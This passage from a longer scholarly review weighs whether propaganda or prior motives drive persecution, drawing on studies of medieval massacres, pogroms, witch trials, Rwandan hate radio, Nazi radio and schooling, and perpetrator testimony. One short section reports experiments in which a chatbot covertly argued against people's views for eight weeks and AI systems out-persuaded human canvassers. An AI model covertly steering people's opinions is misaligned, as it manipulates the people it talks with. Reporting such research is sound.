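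### The same towns six centuries later

In "Persecution Perpetuated" (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used the German part of this record to study how towns that massacred Jews in the plague years behaved in the twentieth century, taking a massacre as a sign that a town was antisemitic. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in towns that had killed their Jews during the Black Death, and the Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was about one and a half times as high there as elsewhere. After 1933 these towns deported more of their Jews, and their people wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*, the Nazis' antisemitic weekly. The link was weaker in trading cities and in cities that had taken in many newcomers.

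The attacks of the 1920s and the vote of 1928 came before Nazi radio and schooling could have had any effect, so they are some of the best evidence for a prior motive. Few Germans in 1928 still believed that Jews were poisoning the wells. If hostility in a town outlasted the story that had once justified it, and people there then adopted new justifications, that largely fits the motive-first account.

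But this hostility could still have come from old accusations, as it could at Kishinev, and *Der Stürmer* itself revived the charge of ritual murder. Finley and Koyama's results also cast some doubt on the measure. If the violence in a town depended on who ruled it, a massacre in 1349 reflects its government as well as its people's feelings. Bishops' seats and free cities may have kept differing from other towns for reasons that had nothing to do with Jews. Voigtländer and Voth, however, checked that their findings were not simply due to a local tendency toward violence or extreme politics.

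### Hunger and debt

Antisemitism can't cause a cold summer, so economists use weather to test whether hardship alone makes persecution more likely. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama matched 1,366 persecutions in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and written records. A drop of about a third of a degree Celsius in average growing-season temperature, a fairly ordinary change, raised the chance of a persecution in the next five years from about 2 per cent to between 3 and 3.5 per cent. When they left out the mass expulsions from Spain and Portugal in the 1490s, the same drop added only about half a percentage point. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor and the state weak. In an earlier version, summarised for VoxEU, weather had no discernible effect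 on expulsions after 1600.

Their main example is the Shepherds' Crusade of 1320. After several years of disastrous harvests, bands of French peasants attacked royal castles in the north and then went south, where they killed Jews in Toulouse, Albi and other towns. The king protected the Jews where he could, and the massacres happened where his power was weak. Contemporaries said that people who owed money to Jews had urged the peasants on.

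This is the third causal order listed earlier, in which a shock produces both the violence and the talk that goes with it. The shock may work through several routes. Hungry people might blame Jews for the bad harvest, rob them because they expected to find money, or frighten a king into expelling them. Anderson and colleagues mention all of these and say that they do not try to explain hatred of Jews itself. Since 821 of their 1,366 cases were expulsions, much of the effect must come from decisions by rulers, who may have cared more about unrest or revenue than about what people were saying.

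Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, come closer to identifying a motive. They divided the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where the law confined most Jews, into 576 squares and followed each from 1800 to 1927. In an average year the chance of a pogrom in a given square was 0.5 per cent. Crop failures raised that chance only during political turmoil, such as a lost war, a revolution or the murder of a tsar. A local crop failure then added 2.9 percentage points, and a general rise in grain prices added 3.8. The famine of 1891, which came in peaceful times, set off no wave of pogroms.

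The violence then depended on what the local Jews did for a living. When turmoil, crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the estimated chance of a pogrom was zero where Jews held none of the moneylending and the smallest share of the grain trade in the Pale, and 12.5 per cent where they held all of both. Squares where Jews dominated other occupations, including trade in other goods, were not at greater risk.

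Grosfeld and colleagues think the violence began with debt. In an ordinary bad year, a Jewish lender would let a peasant pay later because he expected to do business with him again. When nobody knew whether the peasant would be conscripted or lose his land, the lender wanted his money at once, and the peasant, who couldn't pay, attacked him. They argue that this rules out scapegoating, since people who blamed Jews for every misfortune would have attacked Jews of any occupation in any bad year.

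The result counts heavily against the idea that a demonising story is enough by itself to cause violence. The blood libel was familiar in much of the Pale in every year of the study, but pogroms came mainly in three waves. The result also supports the prediction that harm occurs only where a motive exists. The study measured the motive independently of the violence, which was rarely possible in the case histories.

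Belief may still have contributed to the violence. Grosfeld and colleagues counted only attacks on Jews, so their study doesn't show whether peasants in the same crisis also attacked their Christian creditors. If they did not, debt alone doesn't explain the attacks, and an old accusation such as the blood libel is one possible additional cause. Many rioters used the blood libel to justify what they did, as Grosfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The study also can't show whether rioters owed money to the people whose houses they broke into. Pogroms usually spread well beyond moneylenders, to tailors and cobblers to whom the rioters owed nothing.

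Debt seems to have endangered Jews in both the Pale and the plague towns, although economists have cited the plague towns as a case where it protected them. In Strasbourg, the patricians wanted to keep the lenders, while the artisans had a reason to be rid of them and got their debts cancelled. What happened therefore depended a good deal on which group controlled the city.

### Witch trials

Two recent explanations of the European witch trials, one based on motives and the other on stories, cover many of the same events. Early modern courts tried tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, most of them women, and executed about half. Cold weather may also have contributed. Anderson and colleagues cite the economist Emily Oster's work linking cold spells to witch trials, and a study by Edward Miguel that found more killings of supposed witches in Tanzania when rainfall was extreme.

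"Witch Trials" (2018), by Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, explains the trials mainly by religious competition. It draws on records of more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries over five and a half centuries, and of more than 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. Leeson and Russ argued that after the Reformation the two churches had to compete for followers, and that each prosecuted witches to show it could protect people from the devil, much as American parties campaign hardest in states that either might win. Trials were more intense where and when the churches were fighting over territory. Germany, where the Reformation began, had nearly 40 per cent of the accused, while Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland, which stayed Catholic, together had about 6 per cent. Weather, income and the strength of the state mattered little by comparison.

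If Leeson and Russ are right, the authorities had a motive for the trials that did not depend on whether any particular woman was a witch. But the trials could win followers for a church only if the public believed in witches. So the clergy and magistrates had the motive, but they relied on a belief held by the people they wanted to impress. Leeson and Russ measure the competition between churches by battles and similar conflicts, and war also brings hunger, disease and fear, any of which might make people suspect their neighbours.

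*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Xiao, 2024) attributes the trials to the spread of an idea. The study compares the dates of trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of manuals for witch-hunters. The best known was the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, first printed in the 1480s. Villagers had long accused one another of harming cattle or children by magic. Kramer taught that witches belonged to a conspiracy in the devil's service, and explained how to question, torture and sentence them. Cities became more likely to hold trials after editions of the manual appeared nearby, and after neighbouring cities had held trials.

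This is much nearer to the persuasion-first account, since a new and absurd accusation spread and trials followed it. But the manual also gave instructions, so a magistrate who already wanted to convict a woman of witchcraft could use it to learn how, and printers sold it where they expected buyers. Printers issued many editions up to about 1520, then none for roughly half a century, and began again in the 1570s, as the worst period of trials was beginning. These dates do not settle the matter, because the new editions may have encouraged the trials, or publishers may have seen a market. The pause is also awkward for Leeson and Russ, because the Reformation began just before it. They can answer that the two churches competed hardest after the middle of the century, when the Catholic Church was trying to win back lost ground.

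The content of the new accusation probably affected the number of deaths most. A woman accused of killing a cow by magic might have acted alone, but a member of a conspiracy must have had accomplices, so judges tortured her until she named them, and then tortured the people she had named. A quarrel between neighbours could explain the first arrest but not the fiftieth, by which time the court was trying people nobody had held a grudge against. In England, where courts did not normally use torture and the idea of a witches' conspiracy had less influence, chains of trials like these were rare.

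## Studies of propaganda and persuasion campaigns

Printers chose where to sell their witch-hunting manuals, but a hill can block a radio broadcast to one village and not the next, regardless of what the villagers think of their neighbours. A study that uses such an accident in place of random assignment is a *natural experiment*. It can show that a message caused violence, but a message could do so in several ways, only one of which supports the persuasion-first account.

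That account holds only if the message turned people against the outgroup. People who already want to attack may instead learn from a broadcast that nobody will punish them, or they may only use it to coordinate.

| What the message does | Private opinion of the outgroup | Effect on someone who hears it alone | Effect of announcing impunity without any accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades | Worsens | As strong as on a crowd | Few attacks |
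| Gives permission | Stays the same | As strong as on a crowd | As many attacks |
| Coordinates | Stays the same | Weak | As many attacks, if people know that others heard it |

Researchers seldom have data like these, because hardly anyone surveys villagers' views of a minority shortly before a massacre. Economists have therefore had to make inferences from the pattern of the violence.

### Radio in Rwanda

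Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, an ethnic minority that made up about a tenth of the population. They also killed many moderates from the Hutu majority. A Tutsi-led rebel army had invaded in 1990. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane, and within days Hutu extremists took over the government and the killing began.

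Hutu hardliners had founded the radio station RTLM the year before as a livelier rival to the state's Radio Rwanda. It broadcast music, gossip and call-in shows, and quickly became very popular. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, reported atrocities by the rebels and said that Tutsi civilians were in league with them. They said Hutus had to kill or be killed. The war with the rebels was real, and the demonising part of the story was the claim that Tutsi neighbours were part of it.

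In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. He used the position and power of its two transmitters, one on a mountain in the north-west and one in the capital, Kigali, to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country with radio engineers' software. Rwanda is so hilly that reception varied a good deal between neighbouring villages. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district of about ten villages, and allowed for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. Villages with better reception did not differ from the rest in any characteristic he could check.

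He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in Rwanda's community courts, the *gacaca*. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised crimes, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 for attacks they had made as individuals. The courts prosecuted 62 to 69 per cent more people in villages with full radio coverage than in villages with none. Few villages had full coverage, and the average was only about a fifth, so he estimated that RTLM caused about 10 per cent of all participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators. He put the station's share at 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for individual violence.

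Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since a village with few surviving witnesses might have few trials. But in a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers had also lost more children, especially sons, where RTLM's signal was better. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, made no difference to the violence, so radio reception alone does not explain the pattern.

Most of the extra militia violence happened in places where people could not hear the station themselves. When more people within ten kilometres of a village had reception, more of the village's prosecutions were for militia violence. Reception further away had no effect. By his estimate, about 16,000 of the 22,000 extra militia members joined because of broadcasts to neighbouring villages, though the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect about a quarter as large. He found no spillover among people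 who attacked as individuals.

Militia leaders seem to have heard the station, driven to the next village and recruited others. Militia violence also seemed to jump only once the signal covered a large part of a village, which we would expect if people needed to know that many others were listening. In an earlier version of the study, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) modeled broadcasts as bringing more people into violence by making it easier to coordinate. But news and hatred can also travel by word of mouth, and he says he can't separate these mechanisms.

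RTLM also told its listeners, truthfully, that the new government would not punish anyone who killed Tutsis or took their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused as accomplices of the enemy. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed them. In the earlier inequality, the broadcasts reduced the risk of attacking and raised the risk of staying at home, as the rumoured decree did for the villagers of Cheriko. A man could therefore have joined in because of the radio without believing its absurd claims.

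Two other results don't clearly support either side. RTLM had about half the effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Perhaps educated people saw through the accusations, or perhaps they could read newspapers that gave another view of who was winning. The station also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsis were a larger share of the population. That suggests some listeners were weighing the danger to themselves, which they might have done whether they hated Tutsis or feared them.

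### The dispute over RTLM

Before this estimate appeared, the political scientist Scott Straus had argued in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that most writers on Rwanda greatly exaggerated the radio's role. He found that most of the killing took place in April, whereas the most inflammatory broadcasts on record came from mid-May onwards. The international tribunal that tried the station's founders listed only about ten cases in which presenters named people or places that attackers then struck, nearly all around Kigali. Even twenty times as many cases would account for a tiny part of the genocide.

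The evidence on timing is thin, as Straus acknowledges. He had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, only four of which certainly came from the first month, and more inflammatory ones may be lost. He also tried to check whether the killing started earliest where people could hear the station, but he had to guess at its range. Under one of his guesses, killing began early in most of the area around the two transmitters, but it also began early in many places outside that area. The north-west was also the political base of leading extremists, so people there may have started early for other reasons.

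In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (reprinted in 2019), Straus concluded that the radio had "marginal and conditional effects". It showed who held power, helped hardline leaders to coordinate and spurred on some of the most violent men, but only about 15 per cent of the perpetrators he surveyed said that it had led them to take part. His conclusion is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it sounds. If the radio accounts for a tenth of the participants, nine tenths would have taken part without it, so "marginal" is a fair description of its causal share, though it understates the importance of 51,000 perpetrators.

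In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, doubts the estimate. He points out that reception is not the same as listening. Men in Zambia and Kenya carried radios into the fields, and people gathered round them in bars and markets. About 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception. One militia member listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told the neighbours what he had heard.

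If many Rwandans behaved like this, Yanagizawa-Drott's measure does not accurately show who heard the broadcasts. But that would usually make his estimate too low, because some of the villages he treated as unexposed would have heard them. The error would produce a false effect only if villages with better reception had some other reason to be more violent. Danning suggests that terrain may have affected both where people settled and how good their reception was, but he has no evidence that it affected violence.

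Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps to predict its prosecutions. The full statistical model identified the more violent of any two villages 64.4 per cent of the time, and the model without radio did so 64.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that reception explains little of the difference between villages. But villages differed so much for other reasons that a real effect of about a tenth could easily fail to improve the predictions.

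He also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM's coverage and the level of killing, although she had found in earlier work that the killing started sooner where coverage was greater. Comparing communes leaves out the chance differences in reception that hills created between neighbouring villages, so the choice of transmitter sites can again affect the results. Her finding is therefore weaker evidence against the estimate than a failure to replicate the village comparison would be.

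### Nazi radio

German radio provides a second natural experiment because its politics changed twice in about four years, while new and stronger transmitters brought it to more of the country. Until 1929 the stations avoided politics. Then the democratic Weimar government began to broadcast in its own favour and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in five weeks.

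Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 per cent. By these estimates, radio reduced the Nazi vote before the party controlled broadcasting and increased it afterwards. This is some evidence against the claim that nearly all mass persuasion fails, though some voters may have switched in 1933 because the broadcasts made the Nazis look like the winners.

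To measure hostility to Jews in the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported from each city up to 1942 and the antisemitic letters that readers sent to *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. They say most of the deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. A moderately stronger radio signal (one standard deviation) was associated with 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. It made no clear difference to attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials largely organised.

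These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. Adena and colleagues used massacres of Jews in the plague years as a sign of old antisemitism. In cities where these took place, radio had between 2.6 and 3.8 times its average effect. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Whether a massacre happened depended partly on who ruled the city, but using 1924 votes for an alliance that included supporters of the banned Nazi party as the measure gave a similar result. Radio had more effect where more people had voted for the alliance, and typically none where its support had been lowest.

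Adena and colleagues argue that coordination and permission can't be the whole explanation, given the negative effect. Listeners who heard that nobody would punish them for denouncing a Jew might not have changed their behavior, but they shouldn't have become less likely to do it, so some must have changed their minds about something.

They may have changed their minds about the regime rather than about Jews. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the regime, and that some may have become readier to hide its victims. The argument also doesn't apply to the hostile cities, where people may simply have learned from the radio that the authorities would welcome a denunciation. The content of the broadcasts gives this some support. Antisemitic messages were prominent in September 1935, faded for about two years and became constant only from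 the start of 1939, after the period of the letters, so for much of that period listeners heard other messages from the regime more than accusations against Jews.

Knowing people's private opinions at the time would help to settle this, but people in a dictatorship have good reason to hide them. Letters and denunciations can't fill the gap, since a man might inform on a Jewish neighbour because he believed in a conspiracy or because he wanted the neighbour's flat. Still, the results fit the prediction that a story and existing hostility do the most harm together, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that Nazi propaganda affected everyone alike.

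### Children who went to Nazi schools

Permission and coordination are poor explanations of what pensioners told interviewers half a century after the Nazi regime fell. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses the German General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked people in 1996 and 2006 what they thought of Jews. The Press Herald reported that it covered about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. One question, quoted in Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their status as victims for money.

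Germans born in the 1930s were the most likely to hold extreme antisemitic views, and the average opinion of Jews was much worse among those born in the 1920s and 1930s. People born earlier or later were less hostile, so the pattern was not due to older people being more prejudiced. By 1996 antisemitism brought no reward, so those who expressed it probably meant it.

The effect was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Speaking to Sokol (2015), Voth said that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe". He didn't mean that the children had prior motives. A girl of seven owed no Jewish lender money and had lost no business to a Jewish competitor. But her parents and neighbours disliked Jews, and her teachers then told her that these adults were right. Hostility that looks like a prior motive in a grown man may therefore be something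 adults persuaded him of as a child.

Voigtländer and Voth write in their abstract that the indoctrination probably worked through schooling rather than radio or cinema, though they could separate these effects only indirectly. If they are right, their result may be consistent with that of Adena and colleagues. Radio may have prompted more letters and denunciations from adults who were already antisemites, while schools created new antisemites.

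The survey links teaching to belief, but it can't show whether belief led to killing, because children born in the 1930s were too young to carry out the Holocaust. Living through bombing and defeat might have made them bitter even without the teaching, but that would not explain why their views varied with how their grandparents had voted.

### A film and a social network

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), the first American blockbuster, presented an accusation against black men as entertainment. In its fictional story of how the Ku Klux Klan began, black men menace white women and hooded riders rescue them. The film toured the country for five years and reached different counties at different times. The economist Desmond Ang could therefore compare changes in each county after the film arrived with changes in counties where it had not yet been shown.

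Ang's *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate* (2023) reports a sharp rise in lynchings and race riots when the film arrived. In EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023), he estimated that they were about four times as likely as usual in the month after a showing. A Harvard Kennedy School interview published before the study was final gave the figure as five times. Lynchings and riots were rare in any one county in any one month, so even at four times the usual rate, most showings were not followed by violence.

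The organisers of the tour for *The Birth of a Nation* might have chosen stops where the film would sell because white people there were already hostile to Black people. To address this, Ang's study of the Klan's growth in the 1920s used towns that had theatres before the film was made. Those towns were more likely to get the film for a reason unrelated to its message, and the Klan did become stronger there. But they may also have had more of the clerks and shopkeepers who joined clubs of every sort. Robert Kaestner's *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023) re-examined Ang's findings on lynchings and riots, the Klan and present-day hate crimes, so other economists do not take them as settled.

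The rise in violence within a month of showings of *The Birth of a Nation* may have happened because the film persuaded its audience, or because it gathered a few hundred white people in a room where they heard one another cheer. Research on the film's other effects gives better evidence of whether opinions changed. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciliation Narratives* that after showings, public language became more patriotic and less divisive between North and South, and more men enlisted in the army. People had not been waiting for a signal to do these things, which suggests that the film changed how some white Americans thought about their country. That makes it more plausible that it also changed how they thought about black people, though newspapers and enlistment records don't measure opinion directly.

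Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, came closer to distinguishing a lasting change of belief from a momentary prompt. They studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 onwards, including arson and assault. They measured hostile talk by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in otherwise similar towns. During Facebook or local internet outages, most of that difference disappeared.

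If the posts had worked mainly by gradually convincing people that refugees were dangerous, an outage of a few hours or days should have changed little, because people would have kept the beliefs they had already formed. So the result points towards something short-lived, such as fresh anger, encouragement from other users or a plan to meet. It doesn't show that the attackers hated refugees before they used Facebook. Years of posts may have made them hostile, and one more may then have set them off.

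Other studies have found the same pattern as in Germany's radio cities. Danning cites one in which broadband increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas where racism was already stronger. He also cites a study from Croatia, where villagers who could pick up Serbian radio were more likely to support extreme Croatian nationalists, though the broadcasts were not meant to win votes for those parties. Overhearing the other side seems to have made the villagers more hostile, which is a reason to doubt that hostility always comes before the message.

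### Trials of persuasion

Natural experiments depend on an accident being as good as random. In a field experiment, researchers remove that doubt by choosing at random who hears an argument. They also ask people what they think, which the studies of violence could not do. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, nine of them their own. Its best estimate of the effect of visits, calls, letters and advertisements on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people long before the election, but the effect had usually worn off by the time they voted.

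This supports Mercier, but American voters in a general election hear both sides constantly and mostly know which party they prefer. German radio listeners in 1930 and 1933 heard only one side, on a medium that was still new. RTLM also had less effect where more people had been to school and could read a rival newspaper. The trials are good evidence about persuasion between competing campaigns, but weaker evidence about persuasion under a monopoly.

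Chatbots let researchers test sustained, one-on-one argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For some, a chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

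The small effect fits the idea that people aren't easily led without noticing. The large effect is harder to reconcile with the view that persuasion generally fails, though open vigilance allows for arguments changing people's minds. Mercier expected propaganda to fail partly because a poster can't answer objections, but a machine can answer them in individual conversations with millions of people.

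Opinions are easy to change, but an argument from a stranger can also make people do something that costs them money. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that their AI systems out-argued champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Donating to a cause or changing an opinion on economic policy is very different from burning a neighbour's house. A donor gives up a little money for a cause that most people approve of, and risks neither prison nor injury. In terms of the inequality, the moral objection *m* and the risk *c* are close to zero, so a small push is enough. People have often barely thought about their opinions on economic policy, whereas they tend to share their views of a hated minority with family and friends. The participants in these trials also heard the arguments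 alone, and a person can't learn from a chatbot conversation that the rest of the village is ready to act.

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the influence of radio in Rwanda. In the trial reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), some communities listened for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, and others to one about health. Those who heard the reconciliation programme changed their views of what people around them thought proper, for instance about marriage between groups, and behaved more cooperatively, but their own beliefs changed little. If hate radio works in the same way, it may make violence seem normal without making listeners hate anyone more. However, peaceful messages after a genocide may work differently from calls to kill during a war, and no researcher could ethically run a trial of the latter.

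Trials also measure average changes in opinion, which can hide a change in a minority large enough to carry out a massacre. Judging by the average size of a village, Rwanda had a little over seven million people in 1994, so the 51,000 perpetrators whom Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM were about 0.7 per cent of the population. The same share of the participants in the chatbot study would be 22 people. Even if all 22 had moved from one end of the opinion scale to the other, the average would have moved by 0.7 points, less than it moved after eight weeks of covert argument.

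## What perpetrators said and what records show

Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of RTLM's effect can't show which people killed because of its broadcasts. To find out why particular people killed, researchers have read killers' statements to prosecutors and interviewed killers in prison. But killers have reasons to lie. A defendant looks less guilty if he blames his orders, or the propaganda he heard, which fits Voltaire's maxim, than if he admits to hatred or greed. We should therefore expect killers to understate their prior motives.

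### One battalion, two explanations

In July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Most of the men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and this was their first massacre. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept that day. Before the shooting he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted.

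In the 1960s prosecutors in Hamburg interrogated 210 of the men. The historian Christopher Browning used their statements for *Ordinary Men* (1992), and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen also used them for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). The two debated at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published their speeches in Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier's *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (1996). They agreed that very many ordinary Germans had taken part and that most had not needed to be forced, but they disagreed about why.

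Browning thinks that many of the men killed because the others were doing it. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked looking weak. Careers mattered too. Lieutenant Buchmann, the only officer who refused to order his men to shoot women and children, later said that he had a business at home and did not need promotion, unlike the younger career policemen. Another man, asked why he had not accepted Trapp's offer, said he thought he could cope, and that "without me the Jews were not going to escape their situation anyway." He seems to have been thinking about himself and hardly at all about the people he shot.

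Goldhagen thinks a single shared belief is enough to explain why the men killed. In his view, they saw Jews as a powerful and evil enemy, a belief that had become normal in Germany during the nineteenth century, and so they thought the killing was just. He points out that nobody has found a German whom the regime seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews. One member of the battalion said that "so many volunteered that some had to be left behind." Others hung photographs of the killings on a wall, and anyone could order copies.

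His strongest evidence is what guards did on a forced march of women prisoners from the camp at Helmbrechts in the last month of the war. During the march, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered them to stop killing Jews and treat them well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners who had set out. Neither orders nor fear of punishment can explain this. Years of Nazi policy had taught the guards whom they could safely kill, but guards who were indifferent to Jews would hardly have kept killing them against orders.

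The hatred Goldhagen describes consisted largely of a false belief that each generation learned from the one before. Melita Maschmann, a former member of the Hitler Youth, wrote that as a child she accepted that Jews were wicked much as she accepted that the earth was round, because the adults seemed to know. Goldhagen's explanation looks like the motive-first account because this hatred was older than the Nazi regime. His killers did already have a motive in 1942, but a demonising story had created it. Browning's killers fit neither account, since many of them had neither a strong wish to kill Jews nor a strong belief about them.

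### Which statements to trust

Goldhagen left out any statement that favoured the man who made it, unless other evidence supported it. He argued that doing otherwise would be like writing a history of American crime from what criminals tell the police. Browning replied that this rule left Goldhagen with almost nothing except confessions of zeal, so he could hardly have reached any other conclusion.

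In his first interrogation, in November 1964, one policeman claimed to remember only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience. He said that at Józefów he had missed his fourth victim on purpose, run into the woods, vomited, and sat alone for two or three hours. The rule excludes this story because it favours him, but it also admits three killings that he had just denied, and Browning reasonably finds it more believable than the standard denials.

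There is a bias in the other direction too. German law counted killing from racial hatred as murder from a base motive, so a man who admitted hating Jews risked a heavier sentence. We can therefore infer little from the fact that many statements barely mention antisemitism. Goldhagen also relied on a policeman from another unit who said that he had "believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and subhumans". Goldhagen correctly read this as an admission that the man thought the killing was right, but it also lets the man blame whoever made the propaganda.

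Browning looked for witnesses with no such reasons to lie. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. The policemen took part in killing the local Jews, but three of the thirteen always stayed away from these expeditions, and nobody seemed to mind. Rufeisen thought the policemen regarded fighting partisans as proper soldiering and killing Jews as something dirty. His figures are close to Browning's estimate that between 10 and 20 per cent of Battalion 101 refused or evaded the shooting. His account also suggests that the rest were not all enthusiasts, though one officer at Mir plainly was.

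Browning also examined the fourteen young Luxembourgers in Battalion 101, who had not grown up in Germany. One German witness said they were present at every action. Two of them published memoirs in 1986 that described every small act of resistance they could claim but did not mention Jews. Browning infers that they shot like everyone else, because they would have mentioned refusing. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one witness and on what two memoirs left out.

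The battalion also killed non-Jews. In January 1943 some of the men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, mostly women, burned the village and returned to the cinema. Trapp reminded his men at Józefów that Allied bombs were killing German women and children, and German commanders later used the same argument to justify killing Italian civilians. This supports Mercier's point that people who commit similar acts use whatever excuse is available. But his point doesn't explain Helmbrechts, where the guards distinguished carefully between Jews and everyone else.

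### What Germans at home believed

Goldhagen argued more broadly that, because the killers were a fair sample of German men, the great majority of Germans would have killed in their place. The historian Ian Kershaw had already studied public opinion in Bavaria. In a 2015 interview with the British Academy, he recalled arriving in Munich in the 1970s as files that nobody had seen for thirty years were coming out of police stations, courts and local government offices. Many were reports in which officials told their superiors what the public was saying.

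In *Popular Opinion and Political Dissent in the Third Reich* (1983), Kershaw concluded that Nazi propaganda had not made most Bavarians want violence against Jews. He wrote that the road to Auschwitz was "built by hate, but paved with indifference." Farmers went on selling cattle to Jewish dealers for years after the party told them to stop. Many people disliked the destruction of November 1938, though often because it wasted property, and few objected to laws that took away Jews' rights.

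Kershaw thought propaganda sometimes worked. *The 'Hitler Myth'* (1987) describes how effectively it built support for Hitler himself. He argued that propaganda worked best when it built on what people already valued or disliked, and much less well when it went against their habits or interests. Mercier's view is similar. Neither view requires Germans to have been free of prejudice. Goldhagen quotes Kershaw's remark that being an antisemite in Hitler's Germany was "so commonplace as to go practically unnoticed", and Kershaw thought people could share this dislike of Jews without wanting to kill anyone.

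The reports are hard to interpret. One used the word *teilnahmslos* to describe how people reacted to a deportation. Kershaw translated it as "indifferent", but Goldhagen thought "unsympathetic" was better, which would make the onlookers hostile. The officials who wrote such reports had careers to protect, and the people they described could be arrested for saying the wrong thing. Browning objected that Goldhagen treated silence and public ritual in a dictatorship as freely given support. But silence could hide approval as well as disapproval, which also weakens Kershaw's case a little.

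If Kershaw is right, most Germans believed enough to let the persecution happen but not enough to carry it out. Voigtländer and Voth's survey suggests that schools had more success with children, so a study of mostly adult opinion may understate what propaganda could do over a longer period.

### Interviews with Rwandan killers

Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators in Rwanda, chosen at random from sentenced prisoners, according to TFF's *Explanations of the popular participation in the Rwandan genocide* (2014). The University of Wisconsin–Madison adds that he chose prisoners who had confessed, because they could speak without fear of incriminating themselves. He estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the violence, but the community courts later prosecuted more than twice as many, so the number remains uncertain.

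By far the most common reason prisoners gave Straus was that Hutus had to kill Tutsis before Tutsis killed them. Many also said that other Hutus had pressured or threatened them, and that refusing would have been worse for them than joining. Straus found little sign of strong hatred before the war. Shaw (2007), in *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide, in World Politics, 2007*, places these findings closer to Browning than to Goldhagen.

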